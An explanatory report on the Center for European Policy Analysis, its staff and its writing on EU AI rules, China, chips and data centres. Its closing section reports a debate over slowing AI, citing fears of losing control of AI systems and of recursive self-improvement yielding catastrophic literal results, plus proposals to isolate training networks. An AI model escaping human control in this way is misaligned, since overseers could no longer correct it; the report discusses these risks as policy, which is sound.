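# The Center for European Policy Analysis and its work on transatlantic technology and AI policy

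## What is CEPA, and how did it come to work on AI?

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) is a nonprofit think tank headquartered in Washington, DC, with offices in London and Brussels. It works on the alliance between the United States and Europe. For most of its history it focused on military affairs, Russia and the countries of the former Soviet bloc, and it now also covers technology. CEPA calls itself nonpartisan and runs four programs: Democratic Resilience, Transatlantic Defense and Security, Tech Policy, and a Defense Technology Initiative. Its president, Alina Polyakova, wrote in an anniversary letter that it had more than 120 fellows and staff (CEPA, 2025).

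CEPA is separate from three other think tanks with similar names: the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and the European Policy Centre (EPC), both in Brussels, and the Centre for European Policy (cep) in Freiburg, Germany.

### A think tank for Central and Eastern Europe

CEPA usually dates itself to 2005, when, by its own account, Larry Hirsch and A. Wess Mitchell sketched the idea on a cocktail napkin. Cause IQ, a database of American nonprofits, instead lists 2007 as the year of formation, and the tax filings on ProPublica's *Center For European Policy Analysis* page begin with that fiscal year. The later date probably reflects CEPA's federal tax-exemption ruling, which Holdings' *Center For European Policy Analysis* profile dates to May 2007. Work had started before then, since the Prague Summit's biography of Mitchell lists him as CEPA's director of research from 2006.

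The founders thought Washington was neglecting Central Europe. Mitchell recalled at a CEPA dinner in 2025 that the Middle East had everyone's attention in 2005, while he and Hirsch believed that events between Germany and Russia directly affected the American national interest. An early author's note in the Hungarian Review describes CEPA's purpose as reinforcing Central Europe's place in US strategy and strengthening diplomatic, commercial and security ties with allies there. CEPA opened a Warsaw office in addition to its Washington one. The organization was small, and Mitchell is the only officer with a salary in its filing for 2013.

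Mitchell was president from 2009 until 2017, when he joined the first Trump administration as Assistant Secretary of State for European and Eurasian Affairs, the senior American diplomat for the region. State Department records give his start date as October 12, 2017. Peter Doran, previously CEPA's executive vice president, ran the organization while Mitchell was away. Mitchell left the department in early 2019 and then returned to CEPA's board as vice chairman, according to a CEPA announcement. Every filing from 2013 to 2023 lists Hirsch as unpaid chairman.

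### The turn to technology

Polyakova appears to have succeeded Doran in 2020, since filings list him as president for 2019 and her for the following year. A sociologist, she had worked on Russian disinformation at the Atlantic Council and then became founding director for global democracy and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, both Washington think tanks. When CEPA announced the appointment, Mitchell singled out her grasp of technology and geopolitics as the reason she could carry CEPA's Central European tradition into new conditions. The board apparently wanted someone whose expertise extended beyond the eastern flank.

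Her case for the change begins with security. At the 2025 dinner she argued that technology companies had become defense companies and vice versa, and that allies were America's greatest advantage over China in the race to innovate. Her anniversary letter also begins with security, discussing autonomous weapons in Ukraine before turning to how AI makes work more efficient. It ends with the hope that democracies will define the world's digital infrastructure. CEPA took up AI because of war and rivalry between states, whereas some organizations did so out of concern for consumers or for the safety of the systems themselves.

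This work began under CEPA's Digital Innovation Initiative. According to tax-filing text reproduced by Cause IQ, the initiative's stated purpose was "to advocate for transatlantic unity on digital regulation" and to keep democracies ahead in technology. An early report, *Divided Digital Europe*, described how Denmark, France, Italy and Poland differed over internet policy. CEPA presented it at an online event in July 2022.

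The team is now called the Tech Policy Program, though it is unclear exactly when the name changed. A 2024 speaker profile from the Warsaw Security Forum still has the old name, but such profiles are often out of date. CEPA's *Tech Policy Program* page was using the new name by December 2024. The program's aims also changed slightly. It now seeks "transatlantic alignment on technology policy", which is broader than unity on regulation, and its list of subjects starts with artificial intelligence, followed by data security, encryption and export controls. The program still aims to keep democracies competitive, in almost the same words as before.

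CEPA also opened an office in Brussels, where the European Union writes its digital rules. It made the digital program the office's "anchor" and put William Echikson in charge of that work. The defense program was to work from both Brussels and London. The launch announcement is undated, but it refers to a history of nearly 20 years, which places it shortly before 2025.

Much of what the program publishes assumes some knowledge of European law and trade diplomacy. The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on AI, which sets duties according to the risk a system or model poses. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, describes the EU's rules on its *Artificial intelligence* page as based on assessing risk before a product reaches the market. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out how online platforms must handle illegal content and systemic risks, such as threats to elections. The Digital Markets Act (DMA)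 sets competition rules for the largest platforms, most of them American. The Trade and Technology Council (TTC) is the formal forum the United States and the EU launched in 2021 to discuss such matters. Export controls are government limits on selling sensitive technology, such as advanced chips, abroad.

### The people

Ronan Murphy directs the program. He was still in the post as of May 2026, since CEPA's current staff list names him alongside two fellows who joined that month. He came to the program from business. According to his CEPA profile, he founded Cloda, a "conversational commerce" company, ran a software firm, managed operations for an Irish event-technology company, and began his career on compliance projects for European financial institutions. He is also working on a doctorate about why businesses adopt conversational technologies.

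The list has 28 names, 21 of them fellows of various ranks. At least four of the fellows have worked for large technology companies, three of them for Google.

Echikson, one of the three, had a long career as a foreign correspondent for American newspapers and magazines before running Google's corporate communications for Europe, the Middle East and Africa for six and a half years, according to CEPA's profile of him. According to his biography at ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, his work at Google included the fights over Google Books and over the "right to be forgotten", the European rule that lets people ask search engines to remove results about them. He later headed the Digital Forum at CEPS, a separate organization that some readers confuse with CEPA.

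Nicklas Lundblad, a senior fellow, has spent some 20 years building policy teams at Google, the payments company Stripe and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It is unclear whether he still works at DeepMind. CEPA's profile of him uses the words "and now DeepMind", while his publisher, Biteback Publishing, writes that he "has served as" DeepMind's head of global policy. This matters to anyone reading him on AI regulation, because he may still work for a leading AI developer.

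CEPA's profile of Heather West describes her former employers without naming them: a very large "social technology" company, a website performance and security company, and a multinational technology company. The consultancy Eurasia Group lists her former employers by name, including Meta, Mozilla, Cloudflare, Google and the law firm Venable. The fourth of these fellows, Hillary Brill, was head of federal government affairs for eBay and PayPal. According to her CEPA profile, she also founded a legislative consulting firm with Fortune 500 clients and had earlier been counsel to two committees of the House of Representatives.

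People who have run policy at these companies know how the rules work in practice, and a past employer does not determine what someone thinks. But the DMA and DSA apply to some of these companies, and CEPA's own page on West does not say which ones she worked for.

Other fellows come from government and intelligence. In May 2026, CEPA (2026) announced the arrival of James Lewis and Laura Galante in its technology program. Lewis is a former diplomat who helped draft the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Galante was the US intelligence community's cyber executive from 2022 to 2025. Elly Rostoum, according to her CEPA profile, is a former intelligence analyst who now teaches courses on China and on the security risks of new technologies at Johns Hopkins University. Kevin Allison,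 who comes from neither field, founded Minerva Technology Futures, which sells advice on the geopolitics of AI. His CEPA profile lists earlier posts at two other advisory firms, Albright Stonebridge Group and Eurasia Group.

### What CEPA publishes

The program's main outlet is Bandwidth, an online journal that Echikson edits and that CEPA dedicates to "advancing transatlantic cooperation on tech policy". It ran 13 articles in September 2026. Six mention AI in the title or one-line summary, on subjects such as the labeling of AI-generated content, the chance of a US–China safety agreement and whether AI companies will ever make money. A seventh covers American policy on chips and computing power. In August, 7 of 14 articles named AI and two more were closely related, one on China's open-source message and the other on the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About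 half of the articles in those two months were about AI, or nearly three-fifths if the related ones are included. The rest covered subjects such as Chinese cranes and cameras, child safety online, satellite communications, wind power and the spare capacity of German car factories.

CEPA described technology policy in 2025 as its fastest-growing body of work, which may well be true, but CEPA as a whole still publishes more commentary on Russia, Ukraine and NATO than on AI. Its combined list of commentary, to which Bandwidth contributes, has 39 items for October 1 to 20, 2026. By a count of the entries CEPA displays, 22 name Russia, Ukraine or NATO in the title or summary, and five name AI.

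Longer reports appear less often. CEPA's *Technology and Innovation* page features *Mapping the Brussels Effect*, on how EU rules tend to spread to other countries, and *Mapping the Spread of Child Safety Rules*. Murphy and West wrote a report on encryption, and Echikson and two co-authors wrote one on how NATO should store its data. In a post carried by Lightnews (2025), CEPA describes its Transatlantic Tech Policy Tracker as an interactive database of American and European approaches to trade and technology policy, and invites readers to check it every week.

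Two other parts of CEPA touch on the subject. The Defense Technology Initiative covers drones, autonomy and the purchase of military technology. Polyakova claims it was drawing attention to drones in 2020, when few others were. The CEPA Forum, the organization's main annual gathering, added its own technology conference in 2024.

### Signed articles and institutional reports

Nearly everything in Bandwidth is commentary by a named author, and CEPA does not present such articles as its own position. In a notice on Europe's Edge, its foreign policy journal, CEPA states that opinions belong to "the author alone" and may not represent its own views or those of any institution the author works for. It also states that it has a strict policy of intellectual independence.

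On July 31, 2026, Bandwidth published an article whose summary described growing Western engagement with Chinese biotechnology as "dangerous". Eight weeks later it published another, about Western drugmakers "partnering with Chinese innovators" against cancer, whose summary expressed no alarm. Anyone who cited either article as CEPA's view would be wrong, or would at least have to explain the other.

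CEPA comes closest to an official line in the reports it issues in its own name. *Tech 2030* (2025), a plan for technology cooperation between Europe and the United States, was published under the name of CEPA's International Leadership Council, whose members led the project, and Polyakova presented it in her letter as CEPA's report. *Unleashing Defense Innovation* (May 2026) also has the council as its author. A long report signed by individual fellows, such as the one on encryption, has CEPA's imprint and probably had more editing than an article in Bandwidth, but it is safer to credit its arguments to the people who signed it.

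## What does CEPA say about Europe's AI and digital rules?

*Tech 2030*, published in September 2025, is CEPA's fullest statement in its own name on Europe's AI and digital rules. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, and Anja Manuel, who runs the Aspen Strategy Group, chaired the project. CEPA thanks several people for their advice, including Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, and Molly Montgomery, a public policy director at Meta who sits on CEPA's board. It says the content does not necessarily reflect their views.

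### What Tech 2030 proposes

CEPA starts from the goal of independence from China, which it says only a partnership between the United States and Europe can provide. It holds that the United States has pulled far ahead of Europe in key digital technologies, and that a stagnating Europe would be a poor trading partner and a weaker ally. CEPA therefore bases much of its case for European reform on American interests, such as access to 450 million consumers and a $71.1 billion US surplus in services trade.

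CEPA proposes eight deals, three of them on AI and data. In the first, Washington would reassure Europeans that it will not use a "kill switch" to cut them off from advanced technology. The EU would in turn adopt a single list of controlled exports, since Brussels can now only advise national governments. The second deal would preserve the Data Privacy Framework, the agreement that lets companies move personal data across the Atlantic. In the third, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would cooperate with European counterparts, and Europe would adapt how it implements the AI Act so that companies can comply more easily.

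The other five proposed deals cover hardware, defense and raw materials. A semiconductor pact would combine American and British chip design with machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of equipment for printing the most advanced chips. CEPA also wants the two sides to coordinate standards for encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and to invest jointly in space so that Europe does not duplicate American projects. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to spend 1.5% of GDP on broader security, and CEPA suggests that they use US technology companies for the cybersecurity part. The last deal, a "Free Road Initiative," would finance supplies of critical minerals as an alternative to China's Belt and Road program.

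Most of the remaining advice is for Europe, and it fills three pages, compared with less than one for American technology companies. CEPA tells the EU to learn from President Trump's AI Action Plan and to "put down the quill". It also urges great care over fines under the DMA and DSA, because both laws are deeply unpopular in Washington and large fines would antagonize the Americans without making European companies more competitive. The concern about antagonizing the Americans is an argument from trade diplomacy, and it would apply regardless of the laws' merits.

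On digital sovereignty, the aim of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology suppliers, CEPA takes a middle position that it calls "digital pragmatism". It argues that Europeans should build their own capabilities and even rely less on the United States overall, but should not shut out foreign suppliers, because Europe cannot practically digitize without American companies. It is hard to tell which policies CEPA would accept, since a rule that favored European cloud providers in public contracts would both build capability and exclude foreign suppliers. The law firm Steptoe warned of similar measures in *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, which describes a planned package extending "Buy European" rules to technology.

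For the economy as a whole, CEPA points to the recommendations of two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness has become the standard reference for those who want the EU to change course. *Tech 2030* cites his estimate that Europe needs up to €800 billion in investment.

CEPA wrongly writes in the report that Europe's "highest court" has ruled the Data Privacy Framework "adequate". The September 2025 ruling came from the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and litigants can appeal its judgments to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice struck down both of the framework's predecessors, so companies have less certainty than CEPA's wording implies. The claim has no footnote, and most of the report's notes give August 26 as the date of access, so CEPA may have added the claim shortly before publication.

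### The AI Act, from draft to delay

CEPA has published commentary on the AI Act since the law was a draft, and its early worry was disunity between the United States and Europe. CEPA's *The Race to AI*, which appeared after the Commission's 2021 proposal, said the planned rules for "high-risk" software made Washington "uncomfortable". It warned that without a transatlantic partnership, China and Russia would meet little opposition as they spread AI for mass surveillance.

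When negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor of the news outlet Euractiv, explained it in CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal*. He expected the bans to apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4 after a year, and the rest in the first half of 2026. Those intervals were nearly right. He was less sure about enforcement, because the new AI Office had no defined budget and regulators had gone years without imposing serious fines under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He also thought the Act would either confirm or discredit the idea that other countries copy European rules.

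By the summer of 2025, few countries had copied the EU's AI Act, as Anda Bologa, a senior researcher in CEPA's Brussels office, pointed out in a CEPA article on the calls for a pause. Sweden's prime minister wanted a formal pause, a Czech deputy minister wanted breathing space for companies, and Spain's digital minister favored simplifying the rules without rolling them back. The technical standards that companies needed were still drafts, and several governments had not appointed authorities to enforce the law. Margrethe Vestager, who had steered the Act through negotiation, opposed a pause and argued that reopening the law so early would erode public trust.

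Bologa thought the most likely outcome was a delay of 12 to 24 months, both for the general-purpose model rules due that August and for the high-risk rules due a year later. She thought a delay could be useful, but only if it required visible progress on standards and supervision. Otherwise, critics would see it as a concession to industry.

Echikson, Bandwidth's editor, wrote shortly before the Commission published its simplification proposal, the Digital Omnibus, on November 19, 2025. In CEPA's *Europe Tech Regulation*, he expected a pause of at least a year and no repeal. He reported that Social Democrats, Greens and liberals in the European Parliament had all sent letters of protest, and that digital rights groups and trade unions rejected any change to the AI Act or the GDPR. Echikson himself wanted the Commission to go further. He complained that "deregulate" was still a taboo word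 in Brussels and said Europe would have to deregulate sooner or later.

EU governments gave the AI part of the package their final approval on June 29, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. It took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. The deadlines are now as follows.

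| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI; labeling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
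| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None (new) | December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Bologa and Echikson were both right about the high-risk rules, which were delayed by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. Bologa was also right about the reasons. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU attribute the delay to late standards and the late creation of national supervisory systems, the two problems she had described a year earlier. She was wrong about general-purpose models, whose developers got no extension.

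Neither of them predicted how much the amending law would add. Besides the new ban, it gives the AI Office powers close to those of a competition regulator, including inspections and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Some duties became lighter. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it, and AI in machinery falls under the machinery rules instead of directly under the AI Act. But companies that build general-purpose models face a stronger regulator than before.

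Commentary has since shifted to the parts of the law that took effect on time. *AI's Rubberstamp*, published in CEPA's Bandwidth in September 2026, warns that rules on labeling AI-generated content are spreading and that the labels may mislead people.

### Speech, competition and tariffs

CEPA's authors disagree more openly about the rules for online platforms, which became the subject of a diplomatic dispute in 2025. At the Munich Security Conference that February, Vice President J.D. Vance said that European content moderation policies amounted to "authoritarian censorship", according to *Does the EU's Digital Services Act Violate Freedom of Speech?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. Brendan Carr, head of the US communications regulator, had attacked the DSA in similar terms.

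Bologa responded to this criticism on March 12 in CEPA's *Are Europe's Speech Rules Censorship?*, which answers Trump and Carr by name, but not Vance. She argues that the rules are not censorship. The DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful content, she writes, and they must remove illegal material only after someone identifies it. Platforms have to justify removals and let users appeal, and regulators can investigate a platform that removes too much. Some of the transatlantic disagreement comes from differences in what is illegal. For example, most European countries ban Holocaust denial, which American law permits.

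Bologa concedes that platforms may delete provocative but lawful posts to avoid an EU investigation. Critics raise the same concern. The American site Liberty Nation, in *Google Promotes Internet Censorship in Europe*, mocked her for holding that forcing private companies to restrict speech is different from government censorship. It also singled out her phrase "demonstrably harmful", and the critics have a point here, since "harmful" is a wider category than "illegal". A platform that must reduce the risk of disinformation will sometimes act against lawful posts, for instance by showing them to fewer people. Bologa's defense holds for the text of the law, which doesn't order platforms to remove lawful posts. But she offers no data on whether the threat of fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover leads them to do so in practice.

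Her main complaint is that enforcement is too slow. A false story can do its damage in days, while an investigation has to go through formal objections, a company's response and possible appeals. She therefore wants early fines or interim orders. Six months later *Tech 2030*, an institutional CEPA report, advised the EU to think very carefully before using its DSA penalties at all, which conflicts with the staff researcher's call for early fines.

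Echikson is closer to the companies' position on the DMA. His March 2025 CEPA article, *Europe Regulates US Tech Leaders*, covers the Commission's preliminary findings that Google favored its own services in search and that Apple made it hard for other firms' devices to work with the iPhone. He reports Google's complaint that the DMA sends people searching for flights to comparison sites and leaves most of them paying more for tickets, but includes no response from the Commission or the comparison sites. He also notes that American companies use the DMA against one another, which framing the dispute as Europe against America obscures. Apple's objection to opening up its system, for example, was aimed at Meta.

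The same article discusses the threat of a trade war. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on any country that taxed, fined or regulated American technology companies in ways his administration considered discriminatory or disproportionate, according to Fortune (2025). Brookings' *Will Donald Trump make European tech great again?* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, responded that the DMA and DSA were "untouchable" in trade talks. CSIS's *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions* describes how Trump threatened in August to add limits on chip exports.

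Echikson thought a technology war would hurt both sides. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held over two-thirds of the European cloud market, so Europe would struggle to replace them, and the companies would lose access to a rich market. He wanted Washington to tone down the trade dispute and Europeans to cut burdensome rules and recognize that digital sovereignty could bring "digital poverty". Reinhard Bütikofer, speaking for CEPA in Axios' *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech* (2025), criticized the American habit of attacking European regulation regardless of the reasoning behind it.

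CEPA's authors agree more about the tariffs than about the rules. Bologa called the tariff threats misplaced. *Tech 2030* welcomes the trade framework the two sides reached in the summer of 2025, but says the threats had undercut American demands for higher European defense spending and pushed Europeans to look for domestic technology. Early in 2026, after new American tariff and territorial threats, CEPA's Bandwidth ran an article warning that Silicon Valley could be the first casualty of Europe's trade "bazooka", the nickname for an EU law that allows retaliation against economic pressure.

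### After the Trade and Technology Council

The US and EU once had a forum for such disputes, the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). At its first meeting, in Pittsburgh, they reaffirmed their aim of basing their policies on shared democratic values, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021). By April 2024 they were still working toward compatible rules for AI and other new technologies, and in the USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* they credited the forum with a "vital role". But trade and climate disputes, such as the one over American tax credits for electric vehicles, had long held up concrete progress, according to CSIS's *Key Takeaways from the TTC Ministerial in Sweden*, although CSIS thought the Swedish meeting itself was fruitful.

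*Tech 2030* mentions the TTC once, to say that there is little chance of another forum like it. It does not explain why or assess the TTC's work on AI. The likely reasons are elsewhere in the report. The Trump administration had "yet to stabilize" its position on key policy areas, and it regarded the European laws that such a forum would discuss as attacks on American firms. CEPA's proposals are consistent with this explanation, since they rely on narrower arrangements such as cooperation between standards bodies. CEPA also hoped that the Group of Seven, which France chairs in 2026, would align against China's influence, but feared that it would instead argue about French demands for digital sovereignty.

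### Does regulation hold European technology back?

Most of this advice depends on the idea that European rules hold European technology back. The most striking evidence in *Tech 2030* is that some European technology companies "now say" they spend up to a third of their engineering resources on complying with digital rules. CEPA gives no source for this, though the report has dozens of footnotes, and it does not say which companies, how many, or what they counted as compliance. A few firms may well spend that much, but a maximum does not show what a typical firm spends.

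Echikson relies on Draghi's report and cites a European Policy Innovation Council scorecard, which found that the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations (11.2%) after a year. This is good evidence that Europe reforms slowly, but weaker evidence about regulation, because Draghi, in Echikson's own summary, blamed low growth on the slow uptake of digital technologies, and rules are only one possible cause of that. The items CEPA itself singles out from Draghi and Letta don't require the EU to repeal any digital law. They are a complete digital single market, an EU-wide form of company registration, deeper capital markets and better use of open AI models.

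Other analysts put more weight on investment and talent. Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, writes that Europe invested €19 billion in AI in 2024, against $109 billion in the United States. Fattahi also points to the loss of European talent and doubts that the omnibus will remove such barriers. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026) likewise argues that lower compliance costs will not by themselves make European digital services competitive. Europe's lag in digital technology is also much older than the rules blamed for it. The DMA and DSA date from 2022, and the AI Act's high-risk rules have not yet applied to anyone. Companies can hold back investment because they expect a rule, so the AI Act may already have had some effect, but it cannot have caused a gap that existed before anyone proposed it.

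Defenders of the rules also question where the cost estimates come from. SOMO, a Dutch organization that investigates corporate power, argues in *Innovation or irrelevance* that large technology companies have paid for much of the research behind the claim that regulation kills innovation. One of its examples is a Google-funded study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, which put the cost of the platform rules at 2 million jobs and €85 billion in GDP. A former chief competition economist at the Commission disputed those figures. SOMO also cites an estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

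ITIF told SOMO that the charge was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and that it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' money. It has a point, since an estimate isn't wrong just because of who paid for it. But SOMO's argument is about the whole body of research. If companies mostly fund people who already agree with them, policymakers will see far more studies on the companies' side, even if every author is sincere.

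Defenders also argue that the rules protect fundamental rights. Before the Commission published the omnibus, 127 civil society groups warned of the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history, according to The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*. They objected to the whole package, which also affected privacy law.

The best evidence for CEPA's side comes from EU lawmakers, who concede in the preamble to the 2026 amendments that the AI Act created a compliance burden "heavier than expected". But they attribute the burden to the missing standards and the unprepared national authorities, and maintain that the level of protection should stay the same. This supports the advice in *Tech 2030* to change how Europe implements the AI Act, though it is much weaker evidence for Echikson's view that Europe will have to deregulate.

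## What does CEPA say about China, AI safety and defense?

Rivalry with China is the starting point for CEPA's advice to Europe and for much of its authors' other writing on AI. Of the 30 Bandwidth articles CEPA lists from July 29 to October 1, 2026, 11 mention China in the title or summary. The authors agree that China is a serious competitor in AI, but disagree about how far to rely on its technology and whether Washington and Beijing have enough in common to bargain over safety.

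### Chinese open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. On August 10, CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* opposed banning such models, arguing that a ban would backfire. An American ban would do little about competition abroad, since companies in India or Brazil could still download Kimi K3. American start-ups that build on cheap Chinese models would have to pay more for alternatives.

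Enrique Dans, a senior fellow, explained the appeal of these models two days later in CEPA's *Why China's Open-Source Message Wins*. Many countries think the United States offers closed models that run on someone else's computers, on terms Washington can change at any time. Chinese developers offer cheaper models that a country can adapt to its own languages and run itself. Dans thinks Kimi K3 can compete with some of the best American models.

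Dans does not think China is being generous, because a country that downloads a free model may come to rely on Chinese chips, cloud services, updates and security systems. Chinese models must also follow political restrictions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan, and users who can modify a model may still inherit its biases. Dans is almost as critical of the United States, and writes that its idea of freedom often amounts to the freedom to buy services from American companies on those companies' terms. He hopes Chinese competition will break up oligopolies and lower prices without creating a new dependence on Beijing.

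Dans's main evidence for China's intentions is Xi Jinping's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Xi promised developing countries thousands of training places and promoted a new global AI organization. But Dans names no country that took a free model and ended up dependent on Chinese suppliers, and the model alone would not create that dependence, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever Beijing decides later. The evidence of dependence is better for hardware. CEPA's *Digital Silk Road Builds Big Balkan Shadow* reports that Chinese telecom suppliers remain entrenched in five Balkan countries despite American and European efforts.

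Closed American models carry the opposite risk, that the supplier turns them off. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, writes that a brief shutoff of the most advanced American models has made Europeans want AI sovereignty more. A year earlier, *Tech 2030* had called on Washington to promise that it would not cut Europe off. The shutoff gives Europeans more reason to want that promise, though it probably also makes the promise harder to trust.

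### Chips and data centers

Recent articles in CEPA's Bandwidth mostly advise governments against trying to make all their own chips. *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?* urges Europe to support computing power for AI instead of building a "semiconductor fortress". *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* welcomes a similar shift in Washington from subsidies for chip factories toward computing infrastructure more broadly.

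Two articles from August help explain this advice. One argues that the plants Taiwan is building in the United States, Japan and Europe will not end the world's dependence on the island. The other points out that Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore dominate chip packaging, the step in which manufacturers enclose finished chips and connect them to other parts. No country can therefore make chips entirely on its own. This is a good argument against pursuing self-sufficiency, but dependence on other countries leaves the West exposed. If nobody can replace Taiwan's factories, a blockade of the island would cut off the supply of advanced chips, however many data centers Europe had built.

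CEPA gives less attention to export controls on chips. None of the 30 articles' titles or summaries mentions them, or the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and continued in Paris in 2025. Dans briefly mentions export controls as one of the tools the American government uses to preserve its advantage. He believes that when the dominant power restricts access, China needs only to offer cooperation. He does not discuss the main argument for the controls, which is that they limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. *Tech 2030*, by contrast, accepts the controls.

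In *Data Centers Move Center Stage*, Echikson (2026) is more concerned about opposition to data centers in the United States and Europe. He argues that China could gain an "unbeatable lead" unless Western governments speed up construction. He cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centers, bills in 15 states to ban construction, and moratoriums and freezes on grid connections in Europe. American electricity prices have risen 30% in the past few years, and candidates from both parties are promising to bring them down. In Finland, which has 22 new projects, officials who once worked to attract Google told him of a growing backlash.

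Echikson tells readers that he used to manage government affairs for Google's European data centers, including one in a former paper mill in Hamina, Finland. At the time, governments were eager for the investment, which was often in depressed regions.

His polling evidence is somewhat weaker than the claim in the article's summary that strong majorities on both sides of the Atlantic oppose data center construction. Gallup asked Americans about data centers in their own area, and the European polls found support for reining in expansion, which people could favor while still wanting some data centers. Other US polling gives a similar result, though. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed construction. She adds that local opposition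 blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Echikson's claim that China is about to pull far ahead is harder to accept. He cites a Chinese plan to invest $295 billion over several years and the state's suppression of protest. But according to García Herrero, the largest American data center companies have issued more than $350 billion in bonds this year alone. The two figures are not directly comparable because the Chinese one leaves out private investment, but the plan is still poor evidence for the claim.

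Other Bandwidth articles question whether this building will pay off. *Copycat Tech* asks whether AI models will ever be profitable, and *The AI Financial Fault Line* suggests that China's approach may survive a downturn better than America's. If their doubts are justified, governments that rush approvals now could be left with data centers that nobody needs.

### The case against a pause or a treaty

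The argument over slowing AI down became much more prominent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The risks he lists include losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns.

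On October 1, CEPA's *AI: Let's Not Pause Progress* took the other side, arguing that pacing or banning AI development has its own risks and could mean missing out on benefits. Other CEPA authors argue that China would pull ahead, that the two governments mean different things by safety, and that Beijing would not keep its word.

Amodei accepts that delay does harm. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he expects progress to seem fast even if it is slowed. The argument about lost benefits is therefore much stronger against a long ban than against pacing. People would die if a cure came a year late, but the cure would still arrive, whereas people might never recover from losing control of a powerful system.

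A middle position also exists between stopping now and never stopping. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three things that safe development depends on: progress in making systems safe, the ability to judge how risky they are, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. A government could develop the third without ordering a pause today. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, so his view is not fully independent of Amodei's, though he writes only for himself.

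The fear of losing to China is harder to answer. Amodei shares it, and writes that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. An American slowdown would be easier to defend if China slowed down too, which is why so much of the debate is about a deal between the two governments.

Most of the CEPA fellows who discussed such a deal before the September summit in Washington expected very little. In Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety*, Kevin Allison saw "no realistic path" to an AI agreement, because the two sides define risk differently and Beijing cares above all about protecting the Communist Party. He also expected tension over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Chinese companies of stealing American intellectual property this way. James Lewis thought the summit would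 be about managing rivalry, and noted that China's earlier commitments had mostly produced no results.

Emily Otto, another CEPA fellow, disagrees with Allison about what the two countries have in common. She accepts that they define safety differently but thinks they share the control problem, the difficulty of making a powerful AI system do what people intend. She worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. An imprecise instruction could then produce a catastrophic result that technically followed the instruction, and either government would scramble to stop it. This is a good reply to Allison because the Communist Party would have as much to lose from such a system as anyone else.

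Otto wants the United States to act first. She would forbid American laboratories from fully automating their research and development, and would keep the networks for training and testing advanced AI physically separate from other networks. Amodei has since proposed limiting the speed of this automation rather than prohibiting it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a follow-up essay in which Amodei calls for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, and reports that a 14-day version already operates inside Anthropic.

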